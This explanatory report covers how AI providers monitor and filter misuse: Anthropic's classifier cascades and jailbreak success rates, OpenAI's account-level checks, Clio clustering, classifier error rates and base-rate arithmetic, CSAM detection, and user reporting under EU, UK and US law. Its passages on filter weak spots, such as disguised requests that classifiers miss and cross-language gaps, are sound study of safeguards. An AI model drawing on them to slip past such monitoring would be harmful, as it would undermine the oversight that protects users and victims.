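Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads only to a second check. But the second stage never checks content that the first stage misses, so a provider has to set the first stage's flagging threshold low enough to let very little harmful content through.

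Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, show how much a cascade can save. The "constitution" is a set of written rules that allow, for instance, college chemistry homework but not making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. A language model uses the rules to generate artificial examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard applies its policy directly to each message.

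The first version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper that introduced it, reported that running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation than running the model alone. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

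*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and how the researchers built it. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which checks the prompt and then examines the answer in batches as the model writes it. It evaluates each part of the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmful only in that context. This change made the system use about 50% more computing power, so the researchers added a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

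In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses the internal values, called activations, that the chatbot computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because the chatbot has already computed the activations, the probe requires very little extra computation. In an example the researchers calculated for Google's open-weight Gemma models, the probe needed about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), whereas a small separate classifier needed about eight billion.

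It was hard to train the probe to score unfinished answers because each training label applied to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange can begin with a harmless paragraph, and a simple training method would teach the probe to flag that paragraph too. The researchers gave more weight to the points the probe scored as most likely harmful, so the harmless beginning had little effect on training. They also averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from stopping an answer.

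If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the exchange. The system then combines the raw scores from both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Using both works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

The researchers ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a "shadow" deployment that recorded what the filter would have done. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so it would have blocked five in every 10,000 exchanges. The table compares the four designs.

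| System | Computing cost, with the older design set at 100 | Share of production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design with separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

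Anthropic puts the final system's compute overhead at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the original system.

The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the older design on production traffic. By that measure, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Much of the 87% may therefore reflect different thresholds and measurements. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes all queries the system would have refused, some of which could be harmful.

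The security results are encouraging, but the counts of one, two and five vulnerabilities are too small to rank the newer designs with confidence. All the tests concerned weapons capable of mass harm. A filter for threatening letters might have very different error rates, because ordinary people write angry letters more often than they ask about nerve agents.

Providers can steer or delay an answer in progress as well as block it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at the same time, each for a different harm. If one detects possible spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop Claude from responding. OpenAI may delay an answer to a suspicious user of its developer service while it runs more checks. If the answer fails those checks, OpenAI withholds all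 of it.

### The finished conversation

After a conversation ends, a provider can use slower methods because no user is waiting for a reply. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner after sending an answer and intervenes later if it finds a problem. Anthropic pairs its real-time weapons filters with more powerful offline classifiers that look for attempts to get around them.

Some violations are hard to recognise because each step is innocent on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that judges one click at a time can't distinguish the two.

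Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to detect violations that are visible only across many interactions. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries into an overview of the account's activity. A reviewer couldn't identify a violation from one click, but could from a summary reporting 4,000 clicks on the same advertisement. The method also saves reviewers from reading every interaction. But a detail left out of the first summary can't appear in the overview.

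### The account over weeks

A single request for a frightening letter could be a bad joke, but that becomes less likely if the user asks for it in 20 different ways over a week. Providers therefore track accounts as well as messages. Anthropic, for instance, compares signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in activity, with typical patterns of use.

OpenAI tells developers using GPT-5 that a classifier sorts their requests by risk. If it repeatedly rates a customer's requests as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the customer loses access to the model. The rules currently focus on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

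This could be unfair to a developer with thousands of users, because one user could get the whole product cut off. OpenAI recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. This code stays the same for each end user and doesn't reveal the person's name. In the earlier homework app example, OpenAI could then block one pupil without affecting the others. The codes don't carry over automatically between OpenAI's interfaces, so the developer has to send the same one each time. A mistaken block is also hard to undo, because OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual identifier.

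OpenAI has since built similar checks for models that are especially good at hacking. Its *Cybersecurity checks* covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Automated systems watch for suspicious activity, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend access once the activity passes certain thresholds. For customers with zero data retention, whose inputs and outputs OpenAI doesn't store, the system also blocks individual requests. OpenAI says that it is still calibrating the checks and that they may sometimes flag legitimate security research.

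A user can also spread requests across several accounts. Anthropic's policy forbids coordinating malicious activity this way, and OpenAI may ban a violator's other accounts and try to detect new ones. OpenAI advises developers to look for returning offenders through usernames, email addresses and device IDs, and presumably uses similar information itself. A shared device doesn't prove that two accounts belong to the same person, since many people may use one computer in a family or public library.

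### Clusters of similar conversations

Accounts that share no email address or device may still be doing the same thing. Anthropic can look for such accounts with Clio, a system that groups conversations by subject. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system works.

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
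2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into groups.
3. A model gives each group a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something more specific.
5. Analysts explore the results on a map, which they can colour by features such as language or the share of refusals.

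Clio doesn't need a list of violations in advance. Anthropic used it after the October 2024 launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer, because the company couldn't predict every way people might misuse the new ability. Clio is cheap to run, costing an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects the researchers knew, it assigned 94% to the right broad category.

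Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt for sexual roleplay. Anthropic generally doesn't ban people for a single violation of its rule on explicit content, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated.

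To protect privacy in general research, Clio excludes private information from its summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and uses a final model to remove any group whose description still reveals something private. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups when they audited a run on 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledged that the system can't mathematically guarantee privacy.

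When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its policy, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A practical reason to drop the minimum is that it could hide three people harassing the same victim. But "privacy-preserving" describes the research version of Clio much better than the enforcement version, and users who have heard only about the research version might reasonably expect more anonymity than they get.

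Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme request, because one conversation doesn't form a pattern. It would probably miss one man's letter to a school, though it might find 200 accounts writing similar letters to the same school. Its groups can also include innocent people, so Anthropic doesn't take automatic action based on the groupings alone.

### Why a block does not prove a violation

A real-time filter must allow or stop an answer within moments. Whether the user broke the policy is a separate question that may depend on permission or purpose, which a filter often can't detect. For example, a security tester working for a client may write the same code as a criminal. Anthropic's policy therefore doesn't treat a block alone as proof of a violation, so the company can set a filter cautiously in a dangerous field without accusing everyone it stops.

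Providers usually examine flagged activity more closely. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context and may dismiss the flag. Google combines automated systems with human review and notifies users when it has confirmed a violation. A match with a known CSAM file is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, because it links the upload to an image that someone has already identified. Even so, Anthropic gives users an address for reporting a mistake.

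Repeated blocks can have consequences before anyone establishes a violation. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity checks, a customer that hasn't set up safety identifiers may temporarily lose access for its whole organisation while OpenAI reviews the activity. OpenAI says that giving a mistaken block a thumbs-down doesn't immediately remove checks on the account. A security firm could therefore lose access to the model for several days even though all its work was authorised.

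## How often automated detection is wrong

A filter makes a false positive when it flags something innocent, such as an authorised security test, and a false negative when it lets a real attack through. Three percentages describe how often these errors happen. Recall is the share of violations that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

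Someone deciding whether to believe a flag needs to know the detector's precision. Precision can be very low even when the false positive rate is low, because it depends heavily on how common violations are (the base rate).

### Why most flags can be wrong

Take an invented example. A provider receives 10 million messages, and one in 10,000 breaks its policy, which makes 1,000 violations and 9,999,000 innocent messages. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 950 violations, but it also flags 49,995 innocent messages, so only about 1.9% of its flags are correct. The general formula is:

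precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If one message in ten broke the policy, the same classifier would have a precision of about 95%.

Suppose the provider runs a second check on everything the classifier flagged, and this check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Invented example | Violations | Innocent messages | Precision |
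|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the first check | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 855 | 500 | 63% |

The 63% figure is correct only if the two checks err independently, so that a message wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other harmless message to be wrongly flagged by the second. That is optimistic, because both could easily flag a threat in a crime novel. If the second check kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 5,000 would remain and precision would be only 15%. The second check also clears some real violations, which raises the number the system misses from 50 to 145.

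The provider could instead raise the classifier's threshold. Suppose this cut the false positive rate to 0.05% and recall to 80%. Precision would rise to about 14%, but the classifier would miss 200 violations. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without the recall at the same threshold.

Some violations are much rarer than one in 10,000. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) reports that the organization's tools processed about 1.097 trillion files from January to June and found 1,399,479 suspected CSAM files, or about 1.3 per million. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have wrongly flagged about 5.5 billion of the files processed, so a tool for detecting CSAM at this scale needs a false positive rate thousands of times lower.

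Precision measured on a benchmark can therefore be badly misleading. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a small open-weight classifier on 29,053 chatbot responses in 17 languages, of which 16.6% were unsafe. The classifier missed 360 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1,482 safe ones. Its recall was about 93%, its false positive rate about 6% and its precision about 75%. If only one response in 10,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in 660 would be correct. The error rates may also be higher on other data, because the classifier's developers used its failures on this benchmark as seeds for more training data.

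### OpenAI's CSAM image classifier

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a new image classifier, which OpenAI built with help from NCMEC and offers free to vetted partner organisations. The classifier looks for abuse in images that nobody has identified before and gives a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated.

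According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. By its estimate, switching to the new tool would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and still catch about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

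These two claims are consistent. Suppose the old tool flagged 100 images and ten were abusive, a precision of 10%. If the new tool flagged 52 and still found those ten, its precision would be about 19%. Precision would rise by the same factor, 1 ÷ 0.52 or about 1.9, whatever the starting figure. "Twice as likely" therefore follows from the 48% reduction and isn't separate evidence that the classifier works.

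The headline figures give neither the tools' actual precision nor their recall. An improvement in precision from 2% to 4% would fit them, as would one from 40% to 77%. Both tools could also be missing the same images, and nobody would know without checking uploads that neither had flagged.

The results may also differ on other sites. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) notes that the images came from ChatGPT, and the same classifier would have lower precision on a site where abusive uploads are rarer. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) attributes the 48% to tests with partners, but the other two accounts describe an evaluation by OpenAI.

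The partners' own results, as Newsroom America lists them, measure different things:

- At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is close to a measure of precision, but only for the images about which the classifier was most certain.
- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier's accuracy.
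- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, for one type of material.

On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published a model card with sections on precision, demographic performance and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praised the company for publishing it but pointed out a serious disparity. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed 39% of the images in the first group and between 10% and 16% in the others. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected as abuse of children in the other groups.

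Nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers don't publish model cards. Buyers often can't find out how a tool works. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some vendors train on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age. The combined method can miss abuse images that don't show the child's face, and is presumably more likely to flag a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath.

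### Errors across languages

Studies of text classifiers often report an F1 score (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)), which is high only if precision and recall are both high. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, both sizes of that model scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and just under 80% on ToxicChat, another public dataset. GPT-5, a far more capable general model, scored 79.8% and 81.0%, which is not a clear improvement.

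Scores can fall sharply on text from other languages. *SingGuard* (2026) compared classifiers on two multilingual datasets: PolyGuardPrompts, which relies heavily on translated English data, and RTP-LX, which contains real toxic prompts that researchers collected in several languages. The F1 score of Qwen3Guard, a Chinese model, dropped from 0.84 on the translated data to 0.52 on the real prompts, and WildGuard's fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Several models kept their precision high by flagging very little outside English, so their recall was poor.

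These numbers depend a good deal on how the researchers ran the test. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the same size of Qwen3Guard at 0.79 on RTP-LX in *BabelSafe*. *SingGuard* used the model's "loose" setting, which treats borderline content as safe, and that may explain much of the difference.

The benchmarks' labels can be wrong too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reported its English results both with the original labels and after correcting apparent mistakes in them. Correcting labels is reasonable, but it tends to raise a model's score when its developers mainly check the labels that differ from the model's answers.

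Chatbots' own safeguards may weaken less outside English than separate classifiers do. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgments of chatbots' answers, found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area.

### Dialects and identity terms

A classifier can also mistake the way a group talks for abuse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages on hateful statements and harmless ones that looked similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system's scores did not rank the hateful statements above the harmless ones as reliably as a native speaker could tell them apart.

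More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. The paper also shows why a low false positive rate can be a bad sign. A system that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it, so speakers of that language seem to be treated fairly while abuse against them goes undetected.

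The best evidence on dialect is a 2019 study by Sap and others, cited by Sabadin and colleagues. In that study, models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the problem lay with the people who had labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

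Slurs that a group has reclaimed cause similar mistakes. In 2021 Röttger and colleagues tested four models with HateCheck, a set of short statements that includes harmless ones such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless statements containing reclaimed slurs, and the two commercial services did worst. All four models had almost no trouble with ordinary swearing, presumably because their training data included plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. The models are now old, but the 2026 results suggest that the difficulty remains.

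### Harmless requests and long conversations

*BabelSafe* includes pairs of requests that share a dangerous subject but differ in purpose, much as asking how to recognise a scam differs from asking how to run one. The "simple" pairs differ by only a few words. In the "disguised" set, the harmful requests use professional or bureaucratic language, and the harmless ones mention risky subjects for a legitimate reason. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 existing systems in 13 language settings. The results for five of those systems are below.

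| System | Harmful simple requests flagged | Harmless simple requests flagged | Harmful disguised requests flagged | Harmless disguised requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3, smallest version | 46% | 46% | 47% | 45% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

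The smallest Llama Guard 3 did no better than chance, flagging harmful and harmless requests at about the same rate. OpenAI's endpoint had very few false positives only because it flagged almost no requests, harmful or harmless.

That result overstates the endpoint's weakness, because the benchmark takes its rules from AI regulations, including duties on companies that build or deploy AI, while the endpoint looks for a fixed set of categories such as hate and violence. On six other benchmarks, the endpoint's average F1 score was 0.57. The gpt-oss-safeguard model had an advantage over the others in the table because the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each request. BabelGuard, which scored highest, is Zhao and colleagues' own model, and they trained it on data from the same project.

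The researchers deliberately chose harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and a flag need not lead to a refusal, so the 27% doesn't mean that more than a quarter of ordinary users would run into trouble. On real traffic, Anthropic's weapons filter would have refused only 0.05% of exchanges, harmless or not.

These benchmarks mostly score single messages or short exchanges, so they are little help in judging accuracy in long conversations, where false alarms can add up. If a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.5% checks each of 100 innocent messages separately, and we again assume independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. In practice, errors may depend on the topic, so someone writing a murder mystery might trigger ten flags while someone discussing recipes might never trigger one.

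Longer conversations can also make a violation easier to recognise, if the system considers the context. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of someone telling a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult grooming the child or an older sibling planning a surprise present. They knew of no public dataset, in any language, that tests pairs of harmful and harmless uses of the same message for grooming, coercion or scams.

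### Which mistake is worse

A provider choosing a threshold has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss. If a miss does M units of harm and a false alarm does F, it makes sense to flag an item when the probability of a violation is above F ÷ (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being a violation. If the two are equally bad, it should flag only items with more than a 50% chance.

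Providers have good reasons to set a lower threshold for flagging CSAM than for flagging hate speech. A missed image may show a child whom the police could still rescue, while most hateful messages to a chatbot do less immediate harm. A trained reviewer can also correct many false alarms by looking at the picture, although judging a teenager's age is hard. With hate speech, the reviewer may not know who is speaking or why, and so is less likely to correct a false alarm. Much of what a hate-speech filter wrongly flags is lawful speech, often by members of the groups the rule is meant to protect.

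But a false accusation involving CSAM is much worse for the person accused. OpenAI says that it immediately bans the accounts it reports to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police. Suppose a father uploads a photo of his small daughter's rash to ask whether she needs a doctor. If a classifier wrongly flags the photo, the only harm might be that a stranger sees a private family picture. If the reviewer makes the same mistake, the father could lose his account and become a suspect.

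A low threshold is therefore reasonable for sending an image to a reviewer but not for reporting its owner. If fal had reported every high-confidence flag without review, up to 28% of those reports could have been wrong. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI requires organisations to have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC before they can use its classifier.

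Even a very accurate process would produce some false accusations at this scale. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 127 mistaken reports. Some users say they were wrongly accused. FranklyAnnoying (2025) called the company's automated email "very insulting" in *False Child exploitation policy violation warning from OpenAI?!*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Nobody outside OpenAI can check such complaints without seeing the flagged content.

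In November, OpenAI announced a milder response to people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. It warns them, removes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours. When the detection is wrong, this does much less damage than a ban. However, repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities, and an adult survivor writing a memoir of childhood abuse could set off the same false alarm again and again.

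## How users and outsiders report violations

Providers also learn about violations from people who report them. Suppose the man in the earlier example gets his frightening letter past every filter, prints it and pushes it through his neighbour's door. The neighbour has good reason to complain and has the letter as evidence, but nothing on it shows whether a chatbot wrote it, let alone which one.

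### Complaints about answers and accusations against people

Some reports complain about a model's answer, and others accuse a person of misusing the model. A girl with an eating disorder who gets a 500-calorie diet plan from a chatbot can complain that the model should never have written it, and the provider should then change the model or its filters. When a boy discovers that a classmate has shared a chatbot's cruel poem about him, he is accusing the classmate, so the provider should review a user's account.

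Providers often take reports about other users' content and reports about the model's outputs through the same button or form. OpenAI puts a thumbs-down button under ChatGPT's answers, which leads to a list of issues that includes "Safety or Legal concern". A private chat involves no other user, so someone who tricks ChatGPT into giving bomb-making instructions and then reports the answer is also reporting their own violation. OpenAI's reporting instructions don't promise immunity in that case. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* invites reports about both content that other users share and Claude's own outputs, and one of its forms accepts either.

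Google separates ratings from legal complaints. *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains that users can mark a bad response as "Offensive / Unsafe" or choose "Report legal issue" from another menu. This is clearer, but both options are for reporting what Gemini wrote, not what somebody else did with it.

### The channels at four companies

OpenAI lets people report content in most places where ChatGPT's content appears. Shared conversations have a report button, which people can use without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* Users can also report advertisements and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that other people have set up with their own instructions. They can report a single conversation with a custom GPT or the GPT itself. That option is becoming less important because OpenAI is retiring custom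 GPTs, and personal accounts can't publish new ones. ChatGPT Sites has no report button, so people have to use a web form to complain about it.

OpenAI's *Report Content* form has space for links to the material and an explanation. OpenAI asks people who think the content is illegal to name the specific law if they can. They must also attest that the report is truthful and in good faith. OpenAI then sends an acknowledgement and promises to say whether it took action as a result, "as appropriate". It treats the report as confidential but notifies the content's owner if it acts. An owner who had sent the link to only one person could easily guess who complained.

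Anthropic also has a report button on shared conversations. For problems with Claude's answers, it offers a thumbs-down button in some products and an email address. Anthropic says that inbox is meant to help it learn and improve its model, which suits the girl's complaint better than the boy's. It asks people who report safety problems to include enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. Its instructions don't promise an acknowledgement or a decision.

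Google's reporting channels vary by product. Shared Gemini chats have a report button, and people can also report shared notebooks in Gemini Notebook, where Google promises to review material that may be illegal and consider restricting access. When someone reports a response from Gemini in Google's office apps, Google receives the prompts, the response and any documents or emails that Gemini was using as context. An employee who reports an offensive summary may therefore also send Google a colleague's confidential emails. According to an older Google help page, specially trained teams review feedback together with the conversation.

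Google also takes complaints from people whose likeness another user has put into an image or video with the Gemini app without their explicit consent. The complainant must be at least 18, have a personal Google account and verify their identity with a selfie. A 15-year-old whose classmate has made a fake nude of her can't use this process, so she would need to make a legal complaint or contact the police or a child-protection hotline.

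Inflection AI, which makes the companion chatbot Pi, has a simpler system. Its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* tells people to report illegal content through "Help & feedback" in Pi's settings. Because this option is in the app, it is convenient for Pi's users but awkward for people who have never used it.

### Who sees a violation

Thousands of people may see a hateful cartoon posted on a social network, and any of them can report it. The network can usually treat the cartoon like any other post, whether a person or a model drew it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied 40 social platforms and found that just over two-thirds explicitly described how they handled AI-generated content, mostly by applying their existing content rules. OpenAI's Explore feed has a similar audience, because it displays users' posts and ranks them partly by their number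 of likes.

Often the only person who sees a violation in a private chat is the user who committed it, and that user is unlikely to report it. Other people find out only if something leaves the chat. The women whose photographs Grok edited in January could report the pictures because Grok had posted them publicly. They would not have known about the pictures if the users had made them in Grok's own app and kept them private.

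When an output leaves the chat, the person who receives it may have no link to report. A provider could in principle search its stored conversations for the exact words that person received, but it would also have to search millions of innocent people's chats, and a few edits to the text might make the search fail. Images can carry better evidence. Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to images its models generate, and the Gemini app can check a picture for it, which would at least tell a victim which company to contact.

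Parents who find the conversation on their child's phone can report it from the child's account. A hotline may hear from several victims and notice that the same tool made all the images. Researchers can create evidence by posing as users, as the CCDH did when it tested whether chatbots would help with attacks. Each of these groups sees only a small fraction of what people do with chatbots, so a low number of reports is weak evidence that a model is rarely misused.

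A report of a problem may not reach the company that made the model. A pupil who gets a racist answer from a homework app will probably complain to the app's developer. The developer decides whether to pass the complaint on, and it may not want to tell that company that the app's users are breaking the rules.

### What the law requires

Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to let anyone submit a notice about content they consider illegal. The notice should say where the content is, explain why it is illegal and, except in child sexual abuse cases, give the sender's name and email address. The service must acknowledge the notice, decide what to do without undue delay, and tell the sender the outcome and how to challenge it. If it restricts the content or the account, Article 17 generally requires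 it to give the affected user a statement of reasons. The duty to accept notices covers only illegal content, so Article 16 doesn't give anyone the right to report a stranger's legal erotic chat for breaking Anthropic's policy.

Researchers disagree about how much of a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT hosts prompts and custom GPTs, because users provide both and ask OpenAI, at least implicitly, to store them, but they accept that the model's outputs don't meet the definition. They also cite Hacker and others, who argue that the definition excludes large generative models altogether because the model, not the user, produces the text. On either view, the girl with the diet plan probably has no right to a reply under Article 16. The boy has a better case, since his classmate asked OpenAI to store the conversation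 at a link that others could open.

Only online platforms, which make users' content available to the general public, have further duties, including running an internal complaints system and giving priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations approved by national authorities. Lorente and Gardhouse think that most custom GPTs count as available to the general public but that shared links don't yet, because users can't search or browse those links in ChatGPT. If they are right, retiring custom GPTs will remove the clearest reason to treat ChatGPT as a platform. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as within the Act's scope.

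On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced that it was classifying ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to the end of September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The designation gives OpenAI risk-assessment duties like X's, but it doesn't settle who can demand an answer to a report, because the Digital Services Act never states whether a search engine is a hosting service and scholars disagree about it.

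Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 extends the right to complain beyond users to people whom the content is about and parents of affected children. Services must make their complaints procedures easy to use, including for children, and take appropriate action on complaints. These duties apply to search services and to services where users can encounter one another's content. Ofcom has said that a chatbot can be a search service if it searches more than one website. As passed, the Act didn't cover chatbots that only talk to one user at a time and don't search the web.

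The US Take It Down Act applies only to intimate images, including AI-generated ones, that were published without the subject's consent. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state in good faith that publication was non-consensual. The Act covers public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, such as X, and sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It generally doesn't cover private image generators. A successful request removes only the published copies, so a victim who wants the AI provider to act against the person who made the image has to report it to the provider separately.

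Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, has its own rule that covers much of what these laws miss. Apps that generate content with AI must let users report offensive content without leaving the app, and developers should use the reports to improve their filtering and moderation. The rule applies to apps that generate images or have a chatbot as a central feature, but not to apps that merely host AI-generated content or to email apps that use AI to suggest replies. It also doesn't cover websites or iPhone apps, and it doesn't entitle the reporter to a decision.

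| Rule | Who can report | What the service must do | Does it cover an answer in a private chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Anyone | Acknowledge the notice, decide, and tell the reporter the outcome | Probably not |
| UK Online Safety Act | Users, people the content is about, and some parents and carers | Run an accessible complaints procedure and take appropriate action | Only in some cases, such as web search |
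| US Take It Down Act | The person in the image, or a representative | Remove the image and known identical copies within 48 hours | No |
| Google Play's rule | Users of the Android app | Offer in-app reporting and use the reports in moderation | Yes |

The three laws mainly concern material that people publish or find online. Google Play's rule clearly covers the girl's complaint, but it is only a condition for selling apps in its store, and Google can change it at any time.

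### How many reports there are, and what happens to them

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how many reports they send to NCMEC, but not how many they receive from users worldwide. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent NCMEC from January to June 2026, it attributed 12,614 to hash matching and 2,018 to a classifier for new material. These automated methods accounted for about 97% of the reports, so at most 447 could have begun with a user or another source. User reports may well matter more for harassment, because there is no database of known insults to match messages against.

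The DSA requires companies to count the notices they receive in the EU. OpenAI does this in spreadsheets, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. The main risk is mistaking the counts for confirmed violations, because OpenAI sorts notices by what the reporter alleged. If 100 people chose "hate speech" and reviewers found that 60 cases were harassment and 40 broke no rule, the table would still show 100 notices about hate speech.

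The response times can also be misleading. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. If one subcategory had 1,000 notices with a median of 100 hours and another had two notices with a median of two hours, the category's figure would be 51 hours, even though a typical notice took about 100 hours. A figure of "0 Hours" means anything up to half an hour.

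The best outside evidence on replies to user reports comes from a small test, CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. In September 2025, the watchdog's researchers created an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. They then reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through OpenAI's web form. Within two weeks they received one reply, which arrived after seven days, didn't identify the report it was answering and offered no next steps.

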